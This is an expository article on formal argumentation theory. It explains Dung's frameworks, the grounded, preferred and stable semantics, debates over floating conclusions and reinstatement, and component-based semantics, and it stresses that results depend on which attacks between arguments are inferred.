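# Argumentation semantics when the attacks between claims must be inferred

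## Arguments, attacks and what a semantics takes as given

Formal argumentation, a field between logic and artificial intelligence, studies how to decide which claims to accept when some count against others. Its basic model is a graph in which each claim is a point and an arrow runs from each claim to any claim it counts against. A rule called a semantics then determines from the arrows which claims somebody could accept together. Phan Minh Dung introduced the model in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), and much later work builds on it.

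### From a quarrel to a graph

The foreword marking the 25th anniversary of Dung's paper *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, which has the same title with "25 years later" added, includes a short exchange between a parent and a child. The parent tells the child to stop playing and do the homework now, the child answers that there is no school tomorrow, and the parent replies that today is no holiday.

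Call the parent's demand a, the child's answer b and the parent's reply c. The child's answer counts against the demand, because without school tomorrow the homework can wait. The parent's reply counts against the child's answer, because a free day tomorrow does not make today a free day. The graph is a chain:

c → b → a

Most people would say the parent is ahead at this point. The child's answer would have defeated the demand if the parent had stayed silent, but the parent replied, and the child has not yet answered that reply. Dung summed up this intuition in an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and set out to make it exact.

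An *argument* is a claim together with any reasons someone gives for it, and the theory treats the whole as a single point. The *attack relation* R is the set of ordered pairs (x, y) of arguments where x counts against y. For the homework quarrel, R = {(b, a), (c, b)}. An *argumentation framework* is the pair (A, R), where A is the set of arguments and R ⊆ A × A.

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks any member, itself included. The homework framework has five such sets: the empty set, {a}, {b}, {c} and {a, c}. This is a weak requirement, since {b} meets it although the child has no answer to c. The theory therefore adds a notion of *defence*. A set S defends x if S attacks every attacker of x; in symbols, for every y with (y, x) ∈ R there is some z ∈ S with (z, y) ∈ R. The set {c} defends a, because c attacks a's only attacker. It also defends c, because c has no attackers.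 The set {b} does not defend b. Dung says that x is "acceptable with respect to" S. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin (2011), in their survey *An introduction to argumentation semantics*, prefer "defends" as more intuitive, and the rest of this account uses that word.

A *semantics* is a rule that maps every framework to sets of arguments that somebody may accept together, and each such set is an *extension*. Several semantics exist because there are several ways to combine the two requirements. The grounded semantics returns one cautious extension, and the preferred semantics returns the largest conflict-free sets that defend all their members. On the homework quarrel both return {a, c}. This agreement follows from Dung's proof that all the semantics in his paper return the same single extension when there is no infinite sequence of arguments in which each attacks the one before. A finite graph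 meets this condition exactly when it has no cycles.

Given an extension E, an argument is *accepted* if it belongs to E, *rejected* if some member of E attacks it, and *undecided* otherwise. In the homework quarrel, a and c are accepted and b is rejected. Baroni and colleagues use the same chain of three arguments to rule out two other answers. Accepting all three ignores the conflicts between them, and leaving all three undecided is too cautious, since nothing attacks c.

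The third status matters more when two arguments attack each other. In a standard example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, but also a Republican, which suggests that he was not. Each argument attacks the other. The grounded semantics returns the empty set here and leaves both undecided. The preferred semantics returns two extensions, each accepting one argument and rejecting the other. An argument's status therefore depends on the extension, and reaching a single verdict from several extensions requires a further rule for combining them.

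### What Dung abstracted away

Dung describes an argument only by which arguments it attacks and which ones attack it. He leaves out its wording, its premises, the steps from premises to conclusion, who made it, and the order in which the arguments were made. He also leaves out why one argument counts against another, since the attack relation R records only that it does.

Because so little remains, the theory applies to any problem that consists of items and conflicts between them. Dung's plainest illustration is the stable marriage problem, in which equal numbers of men and women rank one another as partners. A matching is stable if no man and woman both prefer each other to their own partners. Dung treats every possible couple as an argument. The couple (m, w′) attacks (m, w) if m prefers w′ to w, and (m′, w) attacks (m, w) if w prefers m′ to m. He shows that the stable matchings are exactly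 the *stable extensions* of this framework, meaning the conflict-free sets that attack every argument outside them.

Dung's larger target was defeasible reasoning, in which further information can overturn a conclusion. By the early 1990s researchers had built many formal systems for it that looked very different from one another. Raymond Reiter's default logic handles rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly unless there is evidence to the contrary". Dung rebuilt it by pairing each conclusion with the assumptions it relies on, and by letting one argument attack another when its conclusion contradicts one of the other's assumptions. The sets of beliefs that Reiter's logic allows then correspond to stable extensions. John Pollock's theory of defeasible reasoning, which came out of philosophy, corresponds to the grounded extension, provided that each argument has only finitely many attackers.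 Dung gave similar translations for logic programs and for a classical solution concept in cooperative game theory. In *An abstract, argumentation-theoretic approach to default reasoning*, Bondarenko, Dung and colleagues (1997) presented a related abstract framework that also covers autoepistemic logic, a logic for reasoning about one's own beliefs.

Dung conceded that nobody can prove a theory of this kind correct, and that convincing examples are the only support it can have. His examples are good support for the step from attacks to acceptance, but they are much less informative about where attacks come from, because a formula determines the attacks in each of them. The preference lists determine which couple attacks which, and a test for contradiction determines the attacks in default logic. Two people who apply the formula to the same input will get the same graph, because neither has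 to interpret anything. No such formula determines the attacks in the homework quarrel. Somebody had to decide that "today is no holiday" counts against "there is no school tomorrow", although both sentences can be true.

### The attack relation as an input

A semantics σ is a function that takes a framework (A, R) and returns a list of extensions σ(A, R), so the attacks R are as much a part of the input as the arguments A. Dung made the division between input and semantics explicit when he sketched how to program an argumentation system. One unit generates the arguments and the attacks between them, and contains everything specific to the dispute. A separate unit determines acceptability with two lines of code: an argument is acceptable if it is not defeated, and it is defeated if an acceptable argument attacks it.

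Later authors kept this division. Baroni and colleagues divide argumentation into three steps, which are constructing the arguments and attacks from a body of knowledge, applying a semantics, and reading off the accepted conclusions. Their survey covers mainly the middle step, which they say is better understood, though the other two are far from trivial. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) explicitly assumes that the arguments and the conflicts between them are given, and says that the theory concerns the status of the arguments. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026), which applies the theory to decisions by language models, starts from the same pair of arguments and attacks that Dung used.

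Acceptance is therefore always relative to R. An accepted argument survives the attacks on the list, which is weaker than saying that it is true or even good. The anniversary foreword draws a related distinction between accepting and believing, since a person may accept a supreme court's ruling without believing it to be right. Acceptance also cannot be used to check the list, because the grounded and preferred semantics give a result for every possible attack relation, and the result for a mistaken relation looks no different from the result for a correct one. Three arguments form nine ordered pairs, counting pairs of an argument with itself, and each pair may or may not be an attack, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible attack relations for three arguments and 2¹⁰⁰ for ten.

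The homework quarrel shows how much the statuses of arguments can depend on the relation between a single pair. In the table below, the child's answer b always attacks the demand a, and only the relation between b and the parent's reply c changes. The table gives each argument's status under the grounded semantics.

| Between b and c | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| c attacks b | a, c | b | none |
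| no attack | b, c | a | none |
| b attacks c | b | a, c | none |
| each attacks the other | none | none | a, b, c |

The demand that the child do the homework now is accepted in one row, rejected in two and undecided in the last. The words of the quarrel are the same throughout, and so is the semantics. (In the last row the preferred semantics would return two extensions, {a, c} and {b}, which leaves the dispute just as open.)

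### Three ways of not knowing the attacks

The simplest kind of ignorance is not knowing whether an attack exists. The child never said that today was a holiday, so a strict reader could hold that the parent's reply misses the point. That reader would leave out the arrow from c to b, which gives the result in the second row of the table. This sort of doubt is common in practice. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which tests how well language models classify pairs of texts, notes that the task often involves ambiguity, context and subtle distinctions between support, attack and neutrality.

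A reader may also be sure that two arguments conflict and still not know which one attacks the other. Dung's paper opens with an example of this, though he does not present it as one. Two people from countries at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. One says that his government cannot negotiate because the other's government does not recognise it. The other replies that his government does not recognise hers either. If attacks followed the order of speaking, the reply would attack the accusation and win. Dung instead records attacks in both directions, so that neither side wins. He relies on a rule that whoever causes a state of affairs is responsible for it unless the action was justified. The rule is plausible, but it is part of his interpretation of the exchange, and neither speaker states it.

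The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. This third argument attacks the retort, and nothing attacks it. Whether the attack between accusation and retort runs one way or both ways, the only extension now contains both of the first speaker's arguments. So an error about the direction of an attack can change the outcome at one point in a dispute but make no difference once another argument is added.

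The same happens in a debate on vegetarianism that the anniversary foreword adapts in simplified form from an online platform. One argument for the diet is that it is healthier, and one against it is that it can cause health problems. A third argument is that we should not eat animals because they are sentient and have rights, and a fourth is that animals cannot have rights. In the foreword's graph, the two arguments about health attack each other, as do the two about rights. There is also a one-way attack from the third argument on the second. The foreword uses the same graph for debates on vaccination and on the choice of a drug, to show how much different disputes have in common.

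In the drug debate, the one-way arrow makes sense. The attacking argument is that a clinical trial rests on too little evidence, and the argument it attacks relies on that trial without answering the objection. The arrow in the vegetarian debate is harder to justify. One argument concludes against eating animals and the other against giving up meat, and conflicting conclusions should produce arrows in both directions, as they do between the two arguments about health. Adding the missing arrow leaves the same three extensions under the preferred semantics, but deleting the existing one adds a fourth, in which somebody accepts both that animals have a right not to be eaten and that a vegetarian diet is a bad idea.

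Someone who doubts whether an attack exists, or which way it runs, assumes that there is a right answer. Sometimes there may be none, because *nothing determines what counts as an attack*. For example, the child in the foreword goes on to say "But I prefer to do my homework tomorrow". This attacks the demand if any statement that counts against a demand is an attack, but it may not if an attack has to offer a reason that the other side could recognise as one. Two readers can therefore draw different graphs even when they agree about everything the child said and meant.

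*Argument mining* is the automatic extraction of arguments and their relations from text. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) describes two of its standard tasks. Relation identification determines whether a directed relation holds between two pieces of text, and relation classification determines its type. Both need a fixed list of types, but there is no common list. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) observe that work on argumentation frameworks typically assumes the arguments and relations are already given. They call argument mining underspecified because one text can be represented in several ways. Datasets differ in the relations they distinguish, and some require the relations to form a tree while others allow any graph.

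Pirozelli and colleagues' own system shows how much such a choice can matter. It uses a language model to find the main conclusion of a text, then the statements that support or attack it, then the statements that support or attack those. The system merges statements that would otherwise form a cycle, because a premise should not draw support from its own conclusion. But this rule covers attacks as well as support, so the output can never show two statements attacking each other. The comparison with Dung is loose, since the system's nodes are single statements and his are whole arguments. Even so, its graphs cannot represent the stand-off over who is blocking negotiations, however well the language model reads the text. It would be odd to call this a mistake about the dispute, because it follows from a convention that differs from Dung's and was chosen before any text was read.

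More careful reading can reduce doubt about whether an attack exists and which way it points, and a probability can express any remaining doubt. Neither helps much when the definition of an attack is unsettled, because until someone chooses a definition, there is no fact for the probability to describe.

Speakers in a debate do not list the attacks between their arguments, so a person or a model has to infer them from what was said before a semantics can be used to score the debate. Some of these *inferred attacks* may point the wrong way, some may be neither right nor wrong until somebody settles on a definition, and other attacks may be missing from the list. The question is how useful it is to know that an argument is accepted, rejected or undecided relative to such a list.

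## The grounded extension and admissible sets

Suppose for now that somebody has supplied the attacks and that the list is right. Finding out which arguments are acceptable is then a matter of calculation. Seven arguments are enough to show how it works. In this example a attacks b, and b attacks c. Separately, d and e attack each other, both attack f, and f attacks g:

a → b → c

d ⇄ e, d → f, e → f, f → g

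The upper line has the same structure as the homework quarrel, with the letters in reverse order. The lower line starts with a stand-off like the one over Nixon's pacifism and adds two arguments that depend on it.

### Building up from the unattacked arguments

The *characteristic function* F takes a set of arguments S and returns every argument that S defends:

F(S) = {x ∈ A : S defends x}

F(S) need not contain S. For instance, {b} does not defend b against a, but it trivially defends a, which has no attackers, so F({b}) = {a}.

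Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives the grounded extension once the result stops changing. The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only arguments that have no attackers, and F(∅) = {a}. The set {a} attacks b, which is c's only attacker, so F({a}) = {a, c}. Argument c attacks nothing, so adding it defends no further arguments, and F({a, c}) = {a, c}. The grounded extension is therefore {a, c}. Arguments a and c are accepted, b is rejected, and d, e, f and g are undecided.

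The sequence can only grow, because adding arguments to a set never reduces what it attacks, and so never reduces what it defends. With finitely many arguments, it must reach a *fixed point*, a set with F(S) = S. Baroni and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure that is easier to do by hand. It accepts every unattacked argument, rejects whatever those arguments attack, crosses all of them out, and repeats on what is left. Crossing out a and b leaves c without an attacker. Once c is crossed out too, each of the four remaining arguments still has an attacker, so all four stay undecided.

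An argument therefore enters the grounded extension only if its defence leads back to unattacked arguments. The argument d attacks its attacker e, but d has no other defender, so it is not in the grounded extension.

### Sets that can defend themselves

It does count under other semantics. A set S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members (S ⊆ F(S)). The set {d} is admissible, and so is the empty set, which has no members to defend. A *complete* extension must also contain everything it defends (S = F(S)). Someone who adopts a complete extension may abstain on an argument only if the extension gives no grounds for accepting or rejecting it.

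| Kind of set | Condition on S | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-free | no member attacks a member | 35 sets |
| Admissible | conflict-free, and S ⊆ F(S) | 15 sets |
| Complete | conflict-free, and S = F(S) | {a, c}, {a, c, d, g}, {a, c, e, g} |
| Grounded | the smallest complete extension | {a, c} |
| Preferred | admissible, and inside no larger admissible set | {a, c, d, g}, {a, c, e, g} |
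| Stable | conflict-free, and attacks every argument outside S | {a, c, d, g}, {a, c, e, g} |

No admissible set contains b, because a attacks b and nothing attacks a. None contains f either, since the only argument that could defend f against d is e, which also attacks f. That leaves three choices in the upper line (nothing, a, or a with c) and five in the lower (nothing, d, e, d with g, or e with g), giving 3 × 5 = 15 admissible sets. Most of these sets are not complete. For example, {d} defends a and g but contains neither, and adding a would defend c as well.

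Two short proofs connect the rows of the table. One shows that *adding a defended argument to an admissible set keeps the set admissible*. Suppose an admissible set S defends x. No member of S can attack x, because S would then have to attack that member to defend x, and S is conflict-free. Nor can x attack itself or a member of S, because S would then have to attack x in defence, which we have just ruled out. The enlarged set is therefore conflict-free. It also defends all its members, because S already defended them and adding an argument to a set removes none of its defences.

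It follows that an admissible set can be extended with arguments it defends, one at a time, until it contains all of them. Every admissible set is therefore contained in a complete extension, and every preferred extension is complete, since otherwise it could be enlarged and remain admissible.

The other proof shows that every complete extension contains the grounded extension. Any complete extension E contains the empty set. Applying F preserves containment, so F(∅) is contained in F(E), which equals E. Repeating this step shows that E contains every stage of the construction, including the last, which is the grounded extension. The grounded extension is also complete, because it is a fixed point of F and, by the previous proof, conflict-free. Anyone who accepts a complete extension must therefore accept a and c.

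A finite framework always has at least one preferred extension, because the empty set is admissible and can be enlarged only a finite number of times. Every stable extension is preferred, but some frameworks have no stable extension, such as a ring of three arguments that each attack the next. A single mistaken attack can also eliminate a framework's stable extensions. Suppose the example had an eighth argument that attacked itself and had no connection to the others. Both stable extensions would disappear, because no conflict-free set could contain the new argument and no other argument would attack it. The grounded and preferred extensions would not change.

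### Accepted in one extension or in all

There are two standard ways to combine several extensions into one verdict. An argument is *credulously* accepted if it belongs to at least one extension, and *sceptically* accepted if it belongs to all of them. The two notions coincide for a semantics with only one extension.

| Argument | Grounded status | In some preferred extension | In every preferred extension |
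|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | accepted | yes | yes |
| b | rejected | no | no |
| d, e | undecided | yes | no |
| f | undecided | no | no |
| g | undecided | yes | yes |

The grounded and preferred semantics differ most on g. Its only attacker is f, and both d and e attack f. One preferred extension contains d and the other contains e, so both extensions defend g. The grounded extension contains neither d nor e, so it does not defend g against f. For the same reason, f is undecided under the grounded semantics, although both preferred extensions attack it.

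The arguments in every preferred extension are a, c and g, but the set {a, c, g} is not admissible, because none of its members attacks f. Anyone who accepts exactly these three arguments oddly accepts g without accepting any argument that defends it against f. This does not happen with complete extensions. The grounded extension, {a, c}, is complete and is contained in every other complete extension, so it contains exactly the arguments they all share.

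### Acceptance as a game

Whether an argument is accepted can also be determined by a debate between two players. The proponent puts forward the argument, the opponent attacks it, the proponent attacks the attacker, and so on. Modgil describes the general scheme in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*. The players may use only attacks that the given framework contains, the opponent may go back and try a different attack, and the proponent wins if she can answer all of them. Changing which moves are allowed produces games for different semantics.

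In the game for the grounded extension, the proponent may not use the same argument twice in one line of play. If she puts forward c, the opponent replies with b, she answers with a, and he has no reply. If she puts forward g, the opponent plays f. If she answers with d, he plays e. Only d attacks e, and she has already used d, so she loses. She also loses if she answers f with e instead.

Under this rule, the proponent can win against every attack exactly when her opening argument is in the grounded extension. Every argument in the grounded extension entered at some round of the construction, and arguments from earlier rounds defend it. The proponent can therefore always answer with an argument from an earlier round than her last, so she never needs to repeat herself. Conversely, suppose she can win against every attack. Each line of play then ends with an argument that nothing attacks,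 which belongs to the grounded extension. If we work back from there, each of her arguments is defended by arguments already shown to belong, so her opening argument belongs too.

Testing membership in *some* preferred extension requires a game with looser rules for the proponent. She may repeat her arguments, but the opponent may not repeat his within a line of play, and the arguments she uses across the whole game may not attack one another. If the game starts with g, the moves are g, f, d, e, d, and the opponent has nothing new to play. The proponent wins, and the arguments she has used form the admissible set {d, g}. If the game starts with f, she loses as soon as the opponent plays d, because her only answer is e, which attacks f.

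Caminada, in *Preferred Semantics as Socratic Discussion*, compares this kind of acceptance to Socrates' questioning in Plato's dialogues. The opponent draws out what the proponent's claim commits her to and tries to lead her into a contradiction, without arguing for a thesis of his own. In one of Caminada's examples, somebody predicts tax relief. Tax relief would lead to a budget deficit and then a fine from the European Union, and the fine would rule out tax relief. In the seven-argument example, somebody who accepts f must reject both of its attackers, d and e. Her only reason for rejecting d is that she accepts e, which she has already had to reject.

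These results assume that the players find the best moves. A real speaker can lose a debate with an acceptable argument because nobody thought of the reply that would have saved it. Modgil makes a similar qualification for dialogues in which participants introduce arguments as they go, where the outcome matches the semantics only if they make every relevant argument that the statements so far allow.

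### How hard the questions are to answer

The grounded extension is easy to compute. With n arguments, at most n rounds add anything, and each round needs at most one pass through the n² possible attacks. A hundred arguments therefore take at most about a million elementary steps, and careful bookkeeping reduces the number further.

Credulous acceptance under the preferred semantics is much harder in the worst case. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed set is admissible and contains the argument, but there may be exponentially many sets to try. For example, ten separate pairs of arguments that attack each other produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 preferred extensions. Problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check form the class *NP*, and this problem is *NP-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any in the class. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

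Deciding whether an argument belongs to some admissible set is NP-hard, because the standard example of an NP-complete problem, deciding whether a logical formula can be true, can be translated into it. The formula requires at least one item from each of several lists to be true, where every item is a variable or its negation. Each variable and its negation become two arguments that attack each other. Each list becomes an argument that every item on the list attacks, and all the list arguments attack one further argument, t. An admissible set containing t must attack every list argument, so it must contain an item from each list, and it cannot contain both a variable and its negation. Such a set exists exactly when the formula can be true.

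| Semantics | Is x in some extension? | Is x in every extension? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Complete | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

The entries in the right-hand column depend on how hard it is to check a counterexample. A stable extension without x shows that x is *not* in every stable extension, and checking that a set is stable is quick. This puts the question in coNP, the class of problems with quickly checkable counterexamples. For the preferred semantics, checking a counterexample is hard because one must rule out every larger admissible set. This puts the question in Π₂ᵖ, a class that contains both NP and coNP and that computer scientists generally believe is larger than either. The complete semantics does not have this difficulty because the arguments common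 to all complete extensions are exactly those in the grounded extension.

These are worst cases, and they arise only when attacks form cycles. Without cycles, all the semantics give the same answers, so every question in the table is as easy as the grounded one. The only cycle in the example is the mutual attack between d and e. It also causes the disagreement about g, which more computing power cannot resolve.

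### Should anyone accept g?

Prakken's *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* gives an example that supports accepting it. Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland, which suggests that he is Dutch, but his name is Norwegian, which suggests that he is Norwegian. The example assumes that he cannot be both. Dutch people and Norwegians both tend to like ice skating, so he probably likes it in either case. In the graph, let d be the argument that he likes skating because he is Dutch, and e the argument that he likes it because he is Norwegian. Let f be the more general argument that he has no interest in skating because most people have none, and g the argument that skates would make him a good present. One of d and e must be wrong, but f seems to fail whichever it is.

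David Makinson and Karl Schlechta named such results *floating conclusions*, because they float above the conflicting arguments that support them. According to Prakken, researchers generally regard the grounded semantics' inability to yield them as a drawback.

Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, argues that a sceptic may reasonably decline to accept floating conclusions. In his main example, a man's parents are both about to die, each with half a million dollars. The man wants to put down a large deposit on a yacht, but he will lose the deposit unless he inherits at least half a million. His brother writes that their father is leaving his money to the brother and their mother is leaving hers to the man. His sister writes that their mother is leaving her money to the sister and their father is leaving his to the man. Both siblings have always been reliable, and both letters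 imply that he can afford the yacht.

Horty thinks he would be justified in keeping his money, and says that most people who have heard the example share his suspicion, though he hasn't formally surveyed them. One of the letters must be wrong, so it is easy to imagine that both are. The father may be leaving his money to the brother and the mother hers to the sister. Horty also asks the reader to imagine that only the brother's letter had arrived, and then to add the sister's. If the second letter ought to reduce the man's confidence at all, a floating conclusion is less secure than one that rests on a single undisputed argument. This comparison is more persuasive than the agreement Horty reports, because it does not depend on how much money anyone could lose on the yacht.

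The yacht case fits the same graph as the skates case. Here d and e stand for the two letters, f is the argument that the man cannot pay and should keep his deposit, and g is the argument that he should buy. Baroni and colleagues call it a basic principle that the arguments a semantics accepts depend only on the pattern of attacks, and they know of no semantics that violates it. So if both cases have this graph, a semantics that follows the principle cannot accept g for the skates and reject it for the yacht.

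As a remedy, Horty suggests that a sceptic could accept only those conclusions that the same argument supports in every extension. In Prakken's version of the skating example, which lacks f and g, this excludes the conclusion that Rykkje likes skating, because a different argument supports it in each extension. The remedy does not exclude g, because g is a single argument that belongs to both extensions, and only the argument defending it changes. Horty's underlying reason does apply to g, however. Inferring that a conclusion is true because every extension supports it resembles a proof by cases, which needs the assumption that one of the cases holds. Horty sees no general reason for a sceptic to assume that one of the extensions must be right. Without that assumption, nothing guarantees that f has a sound attacker.

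Prakken replies that the formal version leaves out information contained in the troublesome examples. If one witness says that the suspect stabbed the victim and another says that the suspect shot the victim, their disagreement is a reason to distrust both. That reason is itself an argument, h, which belongs in the graph and attacks d and e. Nothing attacks h, so the grounded extension becomes {a, c, f, h}, and g is rejected under every semantics in the table. The skates example has no such argument, because a Norwegian name does not make a birth record less reliable.

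This reply may seem to adjust the input until the right output appears. Horty calls that "wishful formalization" when he discusses a different way of redescribing the yacht example, which splits each letter into two claims. Prakken agrees that nobody should tinker with single examples to get a desired result, and says that the choice of formalisation needs general principles. Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023) look for such principles in *On Floating Conclusions*. They point out that an appeal to missing information doesn't solve the puzzle, since one must still explain why information seems to be missing in some cases and not in others. After comparing ten examples, they conclude that people should accept a floating conclusion by default, but reject it if the conflict discredits the sources or if a compromise between the conflicting claims is likely and does not support the conclusion.

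Two of their examples, both previously discussed by Horty, show what they mean by a compromise. Mary works in Vancouver and her husband lives in Toronto, so she probably lives in one city or the other. Carol works in Alexandria, Virginia, and her husband in College Park, Maryland, but she may well live in Washington, between the two. In the graph, a compromise is an argument k that attacks d and e, is attacked by both, and does not conflict with f. Adding k produces a third preferred extension, {a, c, f, k}, so g is still credulously accepted but no longer sceptically accepted.

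The account fits all ten examples, but Schuster and colleagues used the same ten to choose it, and they gathered opinions informally from people who were mostly academics. They also mention a case that people cannot decide by intuition. Police find a man with stolen jewellery, which he either stole or bought knowing it was stolen. According to Schuster and colleagues, German law allows a conviction for the lesser offence, whereas Dutch law requires evidence of which offence he committed.

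If Prakken is right, the dispute is mostly about which arguments and attacks belong in the graph, so it matters when attacks are inferred from text. A reader may see that two witnesses contradict each other and record the attacks between d and e, but miss that the contradiction discredits them both. The sceptical preferred semantics will then accept g, although the fuller graph would reject it. The grounded semantics leaves g undecided, which is weaker but not wrong. However, it also leaves g undecided in the skating case, where accepting g seems harmless.

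### Does a successful defence restore an argument?

The upper half of the example is also disputed. The argument c is accepted although b attacks it, because a attacks b. Logicians call this *reinstatement*, and all the semantics in the table rely on it. Horty had objected to it a year earlier in *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning* (2001). The paper criticises two systems designed largely for legal reasoning, one of them by Prakken and Giovanni Sartor.

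Prakken reports the objection with this example. Employees of Microsoft tend to be millionaires (c). New employees tend to have less than half a million dollars (b). New employees in department X have at least half a million (a). If a more specific rule beats a more general one, a attacks b and b attacks c, so for a new employee in department X the semantics accept c and conclude that she is a millionaire. But the only specific information about her is that she has at least half a million, which is no reason to think she has a million.

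Horty rejects reinstatement only in what Prakken calls its *direct* form, where all three arguments disagree about the same final conclusion. He accepts the *indirect* form, where a attacks an earlier step in b's reasoning. Suppose one person argues that Tweety cannot fly because an observer identified it as a penguin, and another points out that the observation took place in a blizzard. That restores the presumption that Tweety, being a bird, can fly. The homework quarrel is closer to this form, since the parent's remark, that today is not a holiday, is not a conclusion about homework. Both forms have the graph a → b → c, so a semantics that depends only on the pattern of attacks must restore c in both cases or in neither. Horty's distinction can therefore only be made in how the arguments and attacks are defined.

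Prakken agrees that the employee is not shown to be a millionaire, and blames the way the example represents the rules. New employees are an exception to the rule about employees in general, whatever department they join. This gives another argument against c, one that a does not attack. When it is added to the graph, c is rejected while a still defeats b.

He then gives cases where restoring the argument seems right. John says that the suspect stabbed the victim, Bob says that the suspect did not kill him, and Al says that he did. If Bob is more credible than John, and Al more credible than Bob, it is reasonable to accept John's testimony because the only witness against it has been discredited. In another case, theft should bring at most six years in prison, theft out of poverty at most three, and theft during a riot more than four. The riot rule takes priority over the poverty rule, so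 a poor person who steals during a riot should get between four and six years, and the general limit of six applies again. Prakken's explanation is that a statistic about a narrower group replaces the statistic about the wider one, whereas reasons for a punishment merely outweigh one another. These examples are convincing, but whoever draws the graph must still decide which kind of conflict each one is.

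Horty also proposed a different procedure, in which a reasoner builds arguments step by step and immediately discards the indefensible ones. His example is Larry, a public defender who rents a home in Brentwood. Lawyers are rich but public defenders are not, and residents of Brentwood are rich but tenants there are not. Each argument that Larry is rich loses to a more specific argument that he is not, but it also conflicts with the *other* argument that he is not rich. The grounded extension is therefore empty, and one of the two preferred extensions includes the conclusion that he is rich. Discarding the two losing arguments early leaves the sensible conclusion that he is not rich. Prakken gets the same result by adding the two exceptions to the graph.

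Early discarding causes a problem, however, when two arguments are equally strong, because Horty's procedure then discards both. Prakken illustrates this with Dixon, who is a Quaker and a Republican like Nixon, and lives in Chicago. The arguments for and against his being a pacifist are equally strong, so the procedure discards both, and with them the argument that he has no gun because he is a pacifist. Nothing then opposes the weaker argument that he has a gun because he lives in Chicago, and the reasoner accepts it. Makinson and Schlechta call arguments like the one about pacifism *zombies*, since they are not acceptable themselves but can still stop others from being accepted. In the seven-argument example, discarding d and e as soon as they conflict would leave f without an attacker, so f would be accepted and g rejected. The grounded semantics leaves both undecided, even though Horty's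 procedure is meant to be the more sceptical of the two.

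## Cycles of attack and semantics built on strongly connected components

The only cycle in the seven-argument example was a mutual attack, and the preferred semantics handled it by returning an extension for each side. Longer cycles can be harder. Suppose that three arguments attack one another in a ring, and that one of them also attacks a fourth:

x → y → z → x, z → w

The grounded extension is empty, since every argument has an attacker, and the only preferred extension is empty too. A set that defends x against z must contain y, the only attacker of z, but x attacks y. The same problem rules out y and z, and therefore w, which only y could defend. If the ring had just two arguments, with x and z attacking each other and z attacking w, there would be two preferred extensions, {x, w} and {z}.

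### Odd and even rings

The length of a ring matters because acceptance and rejection alternate along the attacks. In a ring of three where x attacks y, y attacks z and z attacks x, accepting x means rejecting y. That leaves z without an accepted attacker, so z should be accepted, but z attacks x. The same contradiction arises in a ring of five, but in a ring of two or four the statuses are consistent all the way round. A ring of four therefore has two preferred extensions, each containing two opposite arguments, while a ring of five has only the empty one.

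The usual example of an odd ring makes it look less reasonable to treat the ring as a paradox and accept nothing. In *Transfer of semantics from argumentation frameworks to logic programming*, Adamová and Šefránek (2011) describe three witnesses, each of whom questions the reliability of the next. There is nobody to believe in this case, but adding a fourth witness to the ring gives two coherent ways to take sides.

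Baroni and Giacomin, in *A Recursive Approach to Argumentation*, think the number of witnesses should be irrelevant, and they give a case in which it changes whether an argument is sceptically accepted. They add an argument v to the example, and v and w attack each other. The only preferred extension is then {v}, because v can defend itself against w and nothing can defend w against z. If a fourth witness, who says nothing about v or w, joins the ring between z and x, there are three preferred extensions with no argument common to all of them, so v is no longer sceptically accepted.

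Kampik and Nieves (2019), in *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man*, raise a related complaint from economics. Before z enters the debate, x attacks y, nothing attacks x, and an agent accepts x. Once z closes the ring, the preferred semantics accepts nothing, so the agent gives up x because of an argument it doesn't accept either, although the relation between x and y has not changed. Kampik and Nieves point out that somebody could exploit this to change the agent's mind. A falsely recorded attack that closed a ring would have the same effect.

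### One component at a time

A *strongly connected component* is a largest group of arguments in which each can be reached from every other by following attacks. An argument that isn't part of any cycle forms a component by itself. Without v, the example has two components, {x, y, z} and {w}.

The components form a graph in which an arrow runs from one component to another if a member of the first attacks a member of the second. This graph has no cycles. If attacks led from component C to component D and back, every argument in either could reach every argument in the other, so C and D would be one component. The components can therefore be ordered so that attacks between them only run forwards.

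In *SCC-recursiveness*, Baroni, Giacomin and Guida (2005) used this order to build extensions piece by piece. Their scheme assumes that an argument's status depends only on its ancestors, the arguments from which a path of attacks leads to it.

1. Take a component that nothing outside attacks. A *base function*, which differs from one semantics to another, lists the acceptable sets within it. Choose one of them.
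2. Go on to a component whose outside attackers all belong to components already settled, and sort its arguments. An argument is *defeated* if an accepted argument from an earlier component attacks it. It is *provisionally defeated* if no such argument attacks it, but it has an outside attacker that no accepted argument attacks. Otherwise it is *undefeated*.
3. Delete the defeated arguments. If the rest still form a single component, apply the base function to them. If they have fallen apart into several components, run the whole procedure on them.
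4. Continue until no component is left. The chosen arguments together make up one extension, and other choices along the way produce the other extensions.

The third step makes the scheme recursive. For example, an outside argument u might attack s in the four-argument ring p → q → r → s → p. The procedure starts with the component {u} and accepts u, which defeats s. Without s, the ring becomes a chain, p → q → r, which has three components. The procedure then accepts p, deletes q and accepts r, which gives {u, p, r}.

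Baroni, Giacomin and Guida showed that Dung's own semantics all fit the scheme, so they differ only in their base functions.

| Semantics | What the base function allows in a single component | Extensions of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | a lone undefeated argument that does not attack itself, otherwise nothing | the empty set |
| Preferred | the largest admissible sets of undefeated arguments | the empty set |
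| Stable | the stable extensions of the component | none |
| CF2 | the largest conflict-free sets | {x, w}, {y, w}, {z} |

("Largest" means that no bigger set containing this one meets the same condition.)

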